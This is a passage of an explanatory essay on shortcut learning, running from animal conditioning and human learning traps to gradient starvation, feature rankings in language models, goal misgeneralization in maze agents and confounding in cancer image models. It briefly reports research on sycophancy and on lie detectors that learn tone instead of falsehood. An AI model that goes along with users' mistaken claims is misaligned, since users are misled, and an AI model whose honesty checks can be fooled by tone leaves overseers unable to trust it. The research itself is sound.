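| 3 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Many | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

The last column shows blocking. The noise already predicts the shock perfectly, so the error is zero and the light gains nothing. The column before it shows overshadowing, which Pavlov had observed in dogs. Two equally noticeable new cues split the available strength equally. If the noise had three times the light's learning rate, it would end up with 0.75 and the light with 0.25.

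The formula also predicts that a cue can lose strength even though a reward follows it. If a light and a noise have each separately reached a strength of 1, they predict a reward of 2 when presented together. The usual reward is 1, so the error is −1 and both cues lose strength. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* describes an experiment in which Rescorla found this effect, called overexpectation.

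Blocking is useful when the second cue is redundant, but it can also keep a learner relying on a shortcut. Suppose the forager has learned that red caps mean poison, with a strength of 1, and then begins to make spore prints. Purple spores gain no strength from ordinary mushrooms because the cap already predicts the poison. When she meets a poisonous mushroom with a brown cap, purple spores gain 0.2. The two strengths now add up to 1.2, which is too high, and the next ordinary mushrooms lower each by 0.1. The exception has moved a tenth of the red cap's strength to the spores. A safe mushroom with a red cap has the same effect, so after n exceptions the cap keeps a strength of 0.9ⁿ. The spores become the stronger cue after seven exceptions, or about 700 mushrooms if 1% are exceptions.

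### Relative validity

In 1968 Wagner and three colleagues showed that animals judge a cue relative to the other cues present, even when they learn about all of them at the same time. Every trial included a light and one of two tones, and half of the trials ended with the outcome. For one group of animals, the outcome always followed the first tone and never followed the second. For the other group, it followed each tone half the time. The outcome followed the light equally often in both groups, but the animals responded to the light much less when the tones reliably predicted the outcome.

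The Rescorla–Wagner rule explains this result only if animals learn faster from an outcome than from its absence. If all three cues are equally noticeable, the light's strength L always equals the two tones' combined strength, because the light's strength changes on every trial and each tone's changes only on its own half. With reliable tones, the combined strength of the first tone and the light settles at 1, and that of the second tone and the light settles at 0. Adding these gives 3L = 1, so L is 1/3. With unreliable tones, each tone plus the light settles around 1/2 if animals learn equally fast from both, and L is again 1/3. If they learn twice as fast from an outcome as from its absence, each unreliable tone plus the light settles around 2/3, and L rises to 4/9.

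### Fifteen failed replications

Researchers have reported blocking in animals from honeybees to humans, and explaining it became a standard test for theories of learning. *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) reported fifteen experiments on mice and rats that failed to produce it. The researchers had set out to find a reliable procedure for studying blocking, not to challenge it. They ran the experiments in three laboratories, using both shocks and food. They trained the control animals on a different cue in the first stage, so that both groups received the same number of outcomes.

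For the last experiment, the researchers registered their plan in advance and repeated a published procedure, using 60 rats, enough for a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect of the published size. The rats learned about the first cue as expected, but the two groups did not differ in their response to the added one. Across all fifteen experiments, the data were about eight times as probable if there was no blocking as if there was. This result held up fairly well when the researchers left out experiments in which blocking would have been hard to detect because the control animals had hardly responded to the added cue.

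According to *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, Fabian Soto objected that theorists already expected blocking to be weak when both cues come through the same sense, as they did in ten of the fifteen experiments. His objection can't explain the last experiment, where the first cue was a sound and the added cue was a light. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, points to other possible causes of the failures, including how noticeable the cues were and the use of only one kind of control group. *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking* reports that blocking is robust in mice, but that a visual cue needs prolonged training before it can block another.

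Overshadowing also depends on the procedure. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) note that in one kind of experiment it shrinks with longer training or when the cues predict the outcome only weakly. Blocking can be slight in people. In *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations*, 200 volunteers judged which foods caused an allergy, and the effect was only 0.15 standard deviations. Blocking probably does occur, but it is less reliable than the Rescorla–Wagner rule suggests.

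### Attention to good predictors or to uncertain ones

In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, α is fixed for each cue. Other theorists let it change with experience and treat it as the attention an animal pays to the cue. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that attention to a cue rises if the cue predicts the outcome better than the other cues present, and falls otherwise. Kamin's trained rats would then ignore the light because the noise was the better predictor. John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed nearly the opposite in 1980. In their theory, α on each trial equals the size of the prediction error on the previous one, whether the outcome was more or less than expected:

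αₙ = |λₙ₋₁ − ΣVₙ₋₁|.

An animal therefore attends most to cues whose consequences are uncertain, and stops studying a cue once it knows what will follow.

There is evidence for both theories. After learning that colour matters and shape doesn't, animals and people usually learn a new distinction between colours faster than one between shapes, which supports Mackintosh's theory. Hall and Pearce found evidence for the other theory in 1979. Rats were slower to learn that a tone predicted a strong shock if they had already learned that it predicted a weak one than if the tone was new. The tone had been a good predictor, and the rats seemed to have stopped attending to it.

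One way to reconcile the theories is to suppose that animals rely on good predictors when they act, but study uncertain ones when they have something to learn. A forager who follows Mackintosh's theory would look at caps more and more. One who follows Pearce and Hall's would hardly think about caps after a long run of correct predictions, so she would learn little from an exception. The surprise would make her attend closely to the next mushroom, which would probably be ordinary.

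### Taste and illness

A learner can also expect certain cues to matter before seeing any data. In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, Garcia and Koelling (1966) gave thirsty rats sweetened water, and drinking it set off a light and a noise. Some rats then became ill and others received a shock. The researchers later tested the sweet taste separately from the light and noise. Garcia (1981) recalls that the rats that had been ill avoided sweet water but not water paired with the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the reverse. When the team repeated the experiment with food pellets, the rats linked illness to the pellets' taste and shock to the pellets' size.

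A fixed level of noticeability for each cue could not produce this pattern. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, α depends only on the cue and β only on the outcome, so if taste gains more associative strength than light when paired with illness, it must also gain more when paired with shock. The rats must have treated some pairs of cue and outcome as more plausible than others. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* acknowledges that the original study lacked important controls, but describes later research that supplied them.

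This inductive bias probably suits a rat's natural environment, where sickness often comes from bad food and rarely from flashing lights. It also lets the rat learn from very few examples, since the rat doesn't have to test every sight and sound of the past few hours. In Garcia and Koelling's experiment, however, X-rays made some of the rats ill, and these rats associated their illness with a taste that hadn't caused it.

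### Illusory correlations

Prior expectations can also make people see a correlation that isn't in the data. In the 1960s many clinical psychologists asked patients to draw a person and looked for signs of the patients' problems in the drawings. They often said that suspicious patients drew unusual eyes, although research had not supported such signs. In a 1967 study, Loren and Jean Chapman showed students with no clinical training 45 drawings, each labeled with two symptoms of the patient who had supposedly made it. The Chapmans had assigned the symptoms so that they were unrelated to the features of the drawings. The students still reported much the same correlations as the clinicians, including the one between suspicion and eyes.

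These illusory correlations were stronger when people more strongly associated the words for the symptom and the body part. The effect weakened but did not disappear when the Chapmans arranged the drawings so that the true correlation was the opposite of the illusory one. In 1969 they found a similar problem with inkblot tests. Clinicians favoured signs that seemed to fit a diagnosis over less intuitive ones with better research support, and students who saw made-up cases tended to miss the valid signs too.

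Like the rats, the students were more ready to associate some pairs than others. But rats' expectations about taste evolved over a long time, while the students' association between suspicion and eyes may come mostly from figures of speech. Clinicians also seldom received clear feedback about whether a sign had misled them, and they could take their colleagues' agreement as confirmation even though those colleagues shared the same associations.

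### Learning traps

Sometimes a false belief survives because the learner avoids the cases that would correct it. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call this a learning trap. In their experiments, people played beekeepers who decided whether to harvest honey from cartoon bees. The bees varied in four features, such as body pattern and number of legs, and two of these together determined which bees were dangerous. Players earned 1 point for harvesting from a friendly bee, lost 3 for harvesting from a dangerous one, and earned nothing for avoiding a bee.

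Suppose that bees are dangerous only if they have both spots and antennae. Someone who has been stung might decide to avoid all spotted bees. She will never be stung again, so her rule will seem perfect, but she will never discover that spotted bees without antennae are friendly. Of every 16 bees, 12 are friendly, so the true rule earns 12 points and hers earns 8. In *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024), about 20% of people who saw results only for the bees they approached learned the true rule, and about 45% settled on a single feature. Most of those who also saw results for the bees they avoided learned the true rule.

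*The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) reports an earlier version of the experiment that helps to explain the trap. After 64 trials, 101 people took a test without feedback. Those who had seen every result chose correctly 81.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for those who had seen only the results of their own harvests. In computer simulations, learners that narrowed their attention to useful features did better when they saw every result, but fell into the trap when the results they saw depended on their choices. They avoided it when they received the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen bees, so the trap came from which cases they saw rather than how many.

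The trap has proved hard to prevent. Rich and Gureckis tried making each bee more distinctive, adding randomness to the outcomes and hiding some features. According to *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning*, by Hayes, Young and colleagues, these measures either left the trap as common as before or made learning worse overall. Budiono and colleagues found that more solo practice did not help much either.

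Early experience affects which cues people use, though. In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) arranged the first 24 bees for one group so that a single feature seemed to separate safe bees from dangerous ones. In the final test, 42.7% of this group used a one-feature rule, compared with 21.3% of people who saw the bees in random order. Another group saw every kind of safe bee before the first dangerous one, but they were no less likely to use a one-feature rule than the random-order group.

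In *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021) reversed the payoffs, so that people lost 1 point for approaching most bees and earned 3 only for those with a particular pair of features. People were then much more likely to find the two-feature rule. Li and colleagues suggest that frequent losses made people more attentive. But the reversal also changed how people act on a one-feature rule. Someone who approaches all spotted bees now loses a point on half of them, and so keeps receiving evidence against her rule.

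### Children and adults

Young children are less likely to fall into this trap. Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, asked 64 children aged four to seven and 45 adults to choose which blocks to place on a machine. Each right block earned a sticker, or a star for adults, and each wrong one took two away. The blocks came in four combinations of pattern and colour, each shown four times, and one combination was wrong. Children were more likely than adults to report the correct rule at the end, and the odds were about ten times as high for four- and five-year-olds as for adults.

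On the first four trials, children and adults made similar predictions about which blocks would cause a loss. But when they expected a loss, four- and five-year-olds tried the block anyway about 76% of the time, compared with 29% for six- and seven-year-olds and 6% for adults. In a further experiment, adults who saw the kind of evidence children had produced learned like children, and children who saw adult-like evidence learned like adults. The children's advantage was less clear when participants had to apply the rule to blocks of a new colour, where the differences between age groups were not statistically significant.

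Liquin and Gopnik attribute the difference to children being more willing to risk a loss for information. Ohio State University's *Kids' brains are built for distraction* describes a different explanation from the psychologist Vladimir Sloutsky. In his account, adults can hold a plan in mind and filter out everything else, while young children have immature working memories and spread their attention widely. Ohio State University's *Young kids avoid one learning trap that often snares adults* describes an eye-tracking experiment with 30 children and 38 adults, in which Sloutsky and his colleagues changed, without warning, which features mattered. Liu and colleagues report that children who had spread their attention early on were less likely than adults to miss the change. The two explanations are compatible, since a child might both notice more features and mind the losses less.

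### Flaws or sensible policies?

In Liquin and Gopnik's experiment, knowing the rule did not earn the youngest children more rewards. Four- and five-year-olds finished with an average of 8.75 stickers, and adults with 11.16 stars. Exploration is more worthwhile the more often the learner can use what she finds out. Suppose she thinks there is a probability p that a kind of block or bee she has been avoiding is actually good. She expects to meet it N more times, and each good one earns 1 point while a bad one loses c points. If she can learn whether the kind is good from one try, trying gains N points with probability p and loses c otherwise. It is worthwhile when pN is greater than (1 − p)c, or equivalently when p is greater than c/(N + c).

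In the block game, c is 2 and N is at most 4, so an adult who put the chance below one third was right not to experiment. Li and colleagues' bee game was much longer. A person with the one-feature rule would wrongly avoid 4 friendly bees in each of eight rounds, so N is 32 at the start. Since c is 3, even a 9% chance that the bees are friendly justifies trying one at that point, but not near the end of the game. If a mistake could kill her, c is so large that she should try one only if she is almost certain that it is safe.

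It can be sensible to avoid an option on weak evidence, learn less about a redundant cue, or suspect food after an illness. The beekeepers' mistake lies more in their certainty. Budiono and colleagues observe that people with a one-feature rule were typically convinced they had mastered the game, so they saw no reason to spend even a few points on checking. A policy can also stop being sensible when conditions change. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* describes animals whose choices become harmful after people change their environment, and whose populations decline as a result. Some escape by learning, but an animal that wrongly avoids a good food gets no feedback, while one that eats a bad food may notice the mistake if it survives. The forager can check the mushrooms she rejects without eating them, by taking a spore print.

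## Which feature does a neural network rely on when several fit the data?

A neural network passes an input through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes on the result. Training changes every weight a little at a time in the direction that reduces the error on the examples, a procedure called gradient descent. The Rescorla–Wagner rule is a simple case, with one unit and one weight per cue. As in that rule, all the features share one error, so a feature that reduces the error quickly leaves less error to drive learning about the others.

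### How gradient training shares out credit

Suppose a network with one unit learns to recognize poisonous mushrooms from photographs in which red caps always occur with purple spores and brown caps with yellow spores. The cap fills more of the picture, so the unit receives cap colour as +3 for red or −3 for brown, and spore colour as +1 for purple or −1 for yellow. The unit multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results to get a score s. The network's probability that the mushroom is poisonous is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Both weights start at zero, so the first predicted probability is 50% and the error is 0.5.

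At each step, a weight changes by the learning rate times the input times the remaining error. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first poisonous mushroom raises the cap's weight by 0.1 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and the spores' weight by 0.05. The unit then multiplies each weight by its input, so the cap adds 0.45 to the score and the spores add 0.05. The cap adds nine times as much because its input is three times as large and affects both the weight change and the score.

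| Training steps | Remaining error | Cap's part of the score | Spores' part of the score | Spores' part if the network never sees caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 2.04 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 4.13 | 0.46 | 2.19 |

After 100 steps the error is almost zero, so both weights have almost stopped changing. The spores have about a fifth of the influence they would have had without the caps. If the network is now given a mushroom with a brown cap and purple spores, the score is 0.46 − 4.13 = −3.67, which corresponds to about a 2.5% chance that the mushroom is poisonous.

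*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, because frequent features starve rarer ones of the gradient, the signal that changes the weights. In one experiment, the researchers altered pictures of cats and dogs so that light intensity revealed which animal was shown. The network did not learn the whiskers and outlines, although they were still in the pictures.

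*Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows that a small change in the data can change which features a network uses. A network was trained to separate two crescents of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate them, it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When a slight shift opened a narrow gap that a straight line could pass through, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training and the usual penalties on weights did not restore the curved boundary. Penalizing large outputs did, because it slowed the learning of the horizontal coordinate, which the network picked up faster, and allowed it to learn the vertical one too.

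Starvation does not explain every shortcut. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) found that shortcuts can dominate a network even with an output penalty. They analysed linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs, on examples that fall into clusters. In a simple version of their result, a cluster with a share π of the examples has an influence of π/(σ² + π) on the fully trained network, where σ² is the variance within clusters. If σ² is 1, a cluster of ordinary cases with 45% of the examples has an influence of 0.31, and a cluster of exceptions with 5% has 0.05. If σ² is 0.01, the figures are 0.98 and 0.83. The imbalance therefore depends on how much the examples vary within clusters, as well as on which feature the network learned first.

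### Predictivity and availability

In the mushroom example, the network relied on the cap although the spores predicted poison equally well. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. Earlier experiments had mostly varied predictivity alone.

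Hermann and colleagues wanted to vary how well a feature predicts the label separately from how available the feature is, so they generated artificial examples from two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. The sign of the core number matched the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut number matched it 90% of the time or less. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied its number by a larger factor than the core number before mixing both into a list of 100 inputs. They then compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. That classifier also uses the shortcut when it carries extra information, so they counted only reliance beyond that as bias.

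When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased. Linear models had little bias, unlike the linear unit in the mushroom example, which gave the cap nine times the credit. The two features always agreed in that unit's training data. In Hermann and colleagues' data the features often disagreed, so a linear model could fit the data better by giving the shortcut a smaller weight to offset its larger scale.

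Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule that a network with one layer of nonlinear units relies more on the feature with the larger a × μ. Here a is the factor that sets the feature's availability, and μ is the average distance of the hidden number from zero, which rises with predictivity. If one feature has a match rate of 90% (μ = 1.28) and another has 85% (μ = 1.04), the network relies more on the second once it is about 1.24 times as available as the first. The rule predicts which feature the network prefers, but not how strongly.

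In pictures, larger features can be more available. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, and a standard image network relied more on the circle as it grew, even when the square predicted the label better. They also tested photographs of water birds and land birds on water or land backgrounds. The kind of bird matched the label 99% of the time, yet as the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than an ideal classifier's would have. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or taking out its colour all reduced the problem.

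A network can completely ignore a less available feature. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which every image paired a handwritten 0 with a car or a handwritten 1 with a truck. Either the digit or the vehicle was enough to classify every image correctly, but the networks used only the digit. Replacing the vehicle did not change their answers, and neither larger networks nor combinations of several networks solved the problem. However, the 2026 paper found that the strongest components of trained networks can respond to the vehicles, so a network may contain information that its answers do not reveal.

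Penalties on large weights can also make a model use a spurious feature. Suppose the outcome equals the core feature, and a spurious feature correlates with it at 0.8. Without a penalty, linear regression gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the spurious one 0. With an L2 penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights, the best weights are 0.81 and 0.14, because spreading weight across the two correlated features reduces the sum of squares. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove that the penalty with the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in a range where stronger penalties increase reliance on the spurious feature. Tuning the penalty by cross-validation would therefore tend to select a model that relies partly on that feature.

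### The exclusive-or theorem

The core feature may also be harder to learn because it is a combination of inputs. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove what happens in one such case. Each example has d inputs, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they match, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). The third input agrees with the label except in a fraction λ of cases, and the remaining inputs are noise. For example, a mushroom might be poisonous if it is tall or has a ring, but not both, while cap colour correctly indicates whether it is poisonous in all but a fraction λ of cases.

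Neither of the first two inputs predicts the label by itself, so training moves a unit only slightly towards the true rule until the unit has some weight on both. The third input does correlate with the label by itself, so it affects training from the start. Its initial advantage is a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs, or about 100 for 10,000 inputs.

LaBonte and Muthukumar divide the training of a network with one hidden layer into three phases:

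1. In a very short first phase, each unit's weight on the third input takes the same sign as the unit's effect on the answer.
2. The weights on the third input then grow exponentially, until the network's answer on a typical example simply copies that input.
3. For most of the training, these weights keep growing but more slowly, because the network already gets the ordinary cases right with high confidence. The push towards the true rule becomes exponentially small.

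According to the theorem, if λ shrinks towards zero faster than 1/log d as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary cases and 0% on exceptions. This holds even after the network has trained on enough examples that it would have learned the exclusive-or rule had the third input been uninformative. The network trains on fresh examples at every step, so it isn't memorizing a small sample. The number of exceptions it trains on may even grow, but they are too small a share of each batch to have much effect.

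If λ stays fixed, say at 10%, the shortcut instead stops growing when the network is about 90% confident in it. The network's error is then 0.1 on ordinary cases and 0.9 on exceptions. The 90% of cases that are ordinary push the shortcut up by 0.1 each, and the 10% that are exceptions push it down by 0.9 each, so the pushes cancel. But the true rule is right about both kinds of case, so both push it up, by a total of 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. When λ is 1%, the total is only about 0.02.

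In an idealized calculation for a single unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar find that the true rule then grows exponentially and eventually overtakes the shortcut. By their formula, it grows about four times as fast when λ is 10% as when λ is 1%. They also simulated small networks with 100 inputs. When λ was large enough, several units learned the true rule after about 500 steps, while other units kept the shortcut. They call this evidence preliminary and have not proved the result for a whole network.

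### Ranking features by strength

If some features regularly beat others, it should be possible to rank them. In an experiment from August 2026, the author tried this with 37 features of text, including whether a passage was in Spanish or English, whether it contained code and whether it asserted something false. For each of the 663 workable pairs of features, the author trained a classifier on passages where the two went together, such as Spanish code and English prose. The author then tested it on passages where they were separated, in this case Spanish prose and English code, to see which feature it had learned. A second classifier was trained on the reverse pairing, English code and Spanish prose, which brought the total to 1,326 contests.

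The study used two main kinds of classifier. One was a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned by continuing to train the whole model. The other was a probe, a simple linear rule that reads the model's internal activity and leaves the model unchanged. For each kind, every feature got a single strength score, much like a chess rating, and the difference between two features' scores predicted which would win a contest. Scores calculated from all the other pairs correctly predicted a pair's winner in 92.4% of the fine-tuning contests and 96.5% of the probe contests.

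For probes, a feature's strength depended mostly on how far it moved the model's average activity. If f is the shift from English to Spanish and g the shift from prose to code, a probe trained on Spanish code and English prose points roughly in the direction f + g. Spanish prose lies in the direction f − g from the middle. The dot product of these directions is (f + g)·(f − g) = |f|² − |g|², so the probe follows the feature with the larger shift. The size of the shift is close to a direct measurement of availability, but it was a poorer guide to what fine-tuning would learn.

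Language and the replacement of letters with digits throughout were among the strongest features. Lying and sycophancy (here, going along with a user's mistaken claim) were among the weakest. One classifier learned from false passages that were emotional and truthful ones that were flat. It labeled a flat passage about the tides "not emotional" even though every sentence in it was false. A lie detector trained on examples that also differ in tone could easily learn to detect tone instead.

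When the prompt named the weaker feature and said to ignore everything else, the fine-tuned model usually relied on that feature more. With a larger model, which had 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), this worked even for lying. The instruction hardly helped probes, because it changed the model's answer but not how the model represented the passage. The model relied less on a few of the strongest features when the prompt named them, perhaps because there was little room for it to rely on them more.

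A single score for each feature does not fully predict which one a model will rely on. A model trained on confident, happy passages and hedged, sad ones relied on mood, but when trained on confident, sad passages and hedged, happy ones, it relied on confidence. When two features were about equally strong, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly every input, and retraining sometimes changed which feature the model relied on.

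An AI system carried out most of the work, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thinks at least one conclusion is probably wrong, but puts the chance that the overall story is right at about 80%. The biggest worry is the passages, which language models wrote and labeled. Still, the high success rates are hard to explain unless features differ in some fairly stable way, and the probe ranking was almost the same in four other models.

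### Colour or shape?

It is risky to infer such a preference from a single test. Langosco and colleagues, who also ran the CoinRun experiment, trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way. This result might suggest that such agents rely more on colour than on shape.

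Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze to look for the reason. They noticed that when the original program shrank the image for the agent, the line vanished about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time, so they redrew the objects to remove this difference. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many preferred the line and others the gem.

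The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and the green grid. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through either one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that this is why agents that used the green grid chose the green line, while those that used the red grid, where a green line is invisible, chose the gem. When agents had to choose between a red and a green line on a plain black background, they split roughly evenly. These choices accounted for about 56% of the variation in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line, so something else was also involved.

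The apparent preference for colour over shape was thus partly an arbitrary choice between two grids. Of 512 agents that had learned to find a white line, exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn anything meaningful about shape, and they expect more complex agents to show real preferences.

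Brown and Young found the opposite preference in their own mazes, where shape usually mattered more than colour. Each agent's choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of held-out pairs. An agent can therefore have stable preferences that would have been different if its designers had used another maze or random seed.

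### Why networks need a preference for simple rules

Training networks to have no preference for simplicity would be a mistake, even though simple features are often shortcuts. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) shows why, using networks that learn yes/no rules with seven yes/no inputs. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so if a network is given the right answers for 64 of them, 2⁶⁴ rules, or about 20 billion billion, still fit. A learner that picks one of these rules at random gets half of the remaining answers wrong on average, consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems.

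Most of these rules are complex, because each extra bit of description roughly doubles the number of possible rules. Mingard and colleagues set networks' weights at random and recorded the rule each network computed. The probability of any particular rule roughly halved with each extra bit. There are about a thousand times as many rules that take ten more bits to describe, but each is about a thousand times less likely. A network is therefore about as likely to start with a simple rule as with a complex one, and the training data can determine which it learns.

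Mingard and colleagues then weakened the preference for simple rules by starting the networks with more widely spread weights. These networks were still about 10²⁵ times as likely to compute one of the simplest rules as an average one. But after training, they made significantly more errors on new inputs when the true rule was simple, because they tended to settle on overly complex rules. When the true rule was very complex, all the networks did badly. Weakening the preference also led to more errors on handwritten digits and small photographs. The researchers could not make the preference much stronger than usual, so they could not test whether that would help. They also note that networks probably have many other useful biases.

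A network without this preference for simple rules would be more likely to learn a complicated rule that fits the training mushrooms but fails on the next basket than to learn the spore rule. The preference can also protect against a shortcut that is more complex than the core feature, as with the watermarks that Marty and colleagues added to their digits. They suggest that pretraining on varied data could help too, because a network that has already learned much of a complex core feature needs fewer new examples to use it. That might be why naming the feature worked better in the larger language model, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

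However, Mingard and colleagues defend only a preference for simple rules, and one feature can be more available than another even when the rules for using them are equally simple. "Go by the circle" is no simpler than "go by the square", and a rule about the red grid is no simpler than the same rule about the green one. Hermann and colleagues made the background less available by enlarging the bird, which left the rule for telling the birds apart as simple as before. It should therefore be possible to reduce some of a network's reliance on shortcuts without losing the preference for simple rules that lets it generalize.

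## Can interventions and varied conditions separate causes from mere companions?

Anyone who wants a learner to rely less on shortcuts has to know which features are shortcuts. Caps and spores match 99% of the time, and the forager can't tell from that match which of the two matters for poison. She can learn more by taking a third factor into account, by changing something herself, or by comparing her forest with others.

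### Holding a common cause fixed

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach argued in a book that appeared in 1956, after his death, that if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have an earlier common cause. If two geysers a mile apart usually erupt together, for example, they probably share a source. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, the principle applies to events A and B that occur together more often than they would if they were unrelated, so that P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B). Their common cause C makes each of them more likely, and it also satisfies

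P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C),

with a matching equation for cases where C is absent. Once C is held fixed, A and B are no longer correlated. Reichenbach's term for this is that C screens off A from B.

In the forager's forest, C could be a mineral in the soil. Suppose half the ground contains it. Where it is present, 99.5% of caps are red and 99.5% of spores are purple. Where it is absent, 99.5% of caps are brown and 99.5% of spores are yellow. If the two traits are otherwise independent, red caps go with purple spores or brown caps with yellow spores in 0.995² + 0.005², or 99%, of all mushrooms. But on ground with the mineral, brown-capped and red-capped mushrooms are equally likely to be poisonous, at 99.5%, so cap color is no help to a forager who already knows the soil.

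The principle has exceptions. Quantities that drift over time can correlate without any common cause, as Yule showed, and *Common Cause Principle* explains that no single common cause can account for all the correlations between distant particles in certain quantum experiments. Screening off doesn't prove that C is a common cause, because holding C fixed would also remove the correlation between A and B if A caused C and C caused B.

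### Cancer images

Researchers can check whether a trained model relies on a third factor by holding that factor fixed. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to models that predict a tumour's molecular features from microscope images. Such predictions would be faster and cheaper than laboratory tests. The study analysed more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers.

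One of the features was a mutation in a gene called BRAF, which often occurs with microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 tumours have the instability and 80% of these have the mutation, compared with 5% of the other 800. A model that detects only the instability would be right about the mutation in 92% of tumours. But it would give the same answer for every tumour with the instability, so it could not distinguish the 160 that have the mutation from the 40 that don't.

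The real models showed signs of this problem. Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk "Shortcut Learning"* reports that their accuracy fell substantially within groups of patients who shared a feature, such as high-grade breast cancer or tumours with the instability. For some tasks, the models were right just over 80% of the time, compared with about 75% for predictions from tumour grade alone. Pathologists already assess the grade, which describes how abnormal the tumour looks.

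A drop in accuracy within strata does not prove that a model learned nothing about the mutation, because a model that used both signals would also lose accuracy when one stopped varying. The comparison with tumour grade is therefore more useful to a hospital. It suggests that for those tasks the models added about five percentage points to what a pathologist's routine assessment could provide. The researchers see such models as useful for research and for deciding which patients to test first, but not as replacements for molecular tests.

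Researchers can also look for such dependencies before training a model. G-AUDIT scores each recorded attribute of a dataset, such as the hospital, the scanner or the patient's age, on utility and detectability. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability is how easily a model can recover the attribute from the input. An attribute that scores highly on both is a likely shortcut. However, the method can only score recorded attributes, and a high score doesn't distinguish a shortcut from a real cause. Age might score highly because older patients came from a different hospital or because the disease is more common in old age.

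### Why the best predictors include effects

The Markov blanket of an outcome is a set of variables that, once known, leaves no other variable with anything to add to a prediction of that outcome, as *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) explains. These are the features a predictor needs if conditions never change. The blanket normally consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

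Suppose the forager has no time for spore prints, but slugs avoid poisonous mushrooms. The mineral belongs in the poison's Markov blanket because it causes the poison. Cap colour is left out because it tells her nothing more about the poison once she knows whether the soil contains the mineral. An undamaged cap belongs because it is an effect of the poison, and it tells her something even when she knows about the mineral. The number of slugs nearby is unrelated to the poison by itself, but it also belongs because an undamaged cap is strong evidence of poison where slugs are everywhere and no evidence where there are none.

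The forager predicts best in her own forest by using all three. In a valley without slugs, every cap is undamaged, so she may take every mushroom for poisonous if slug numbers hardly varied where she learned and she never found out that they matter. The mineral would still be a good guide, provided it promotes the pigment there too. *Model-Augmented Estimation of Conditional Mutual Information for Feature Selection* (2019) points out that the blanket contains only direct causes when the outcome causes none of the features. This condition often fails in medicine, because symptoms are effects of a disease and doctors diagnose from them. Some medical researchers therefore choose predictors from the whole blanket, and others keep only the causes.

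Poison causes the caps to stay undamaged, so the correlation between the two is not spurious. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) object that many researchers now call any feature spurious if it predicts the label without causing it. Their objection is reasonable, but a genuine correlation like this can still fail when the learner moves to a new environment.

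### What an intervention adds

If a learner has only a correlation between a feature and an outcome, three explanations usually fit equally well. The feature may cause the outcome, the outcome may cause the feature, or something else may cause both. More observations of the same two variables won't rule out any of them.

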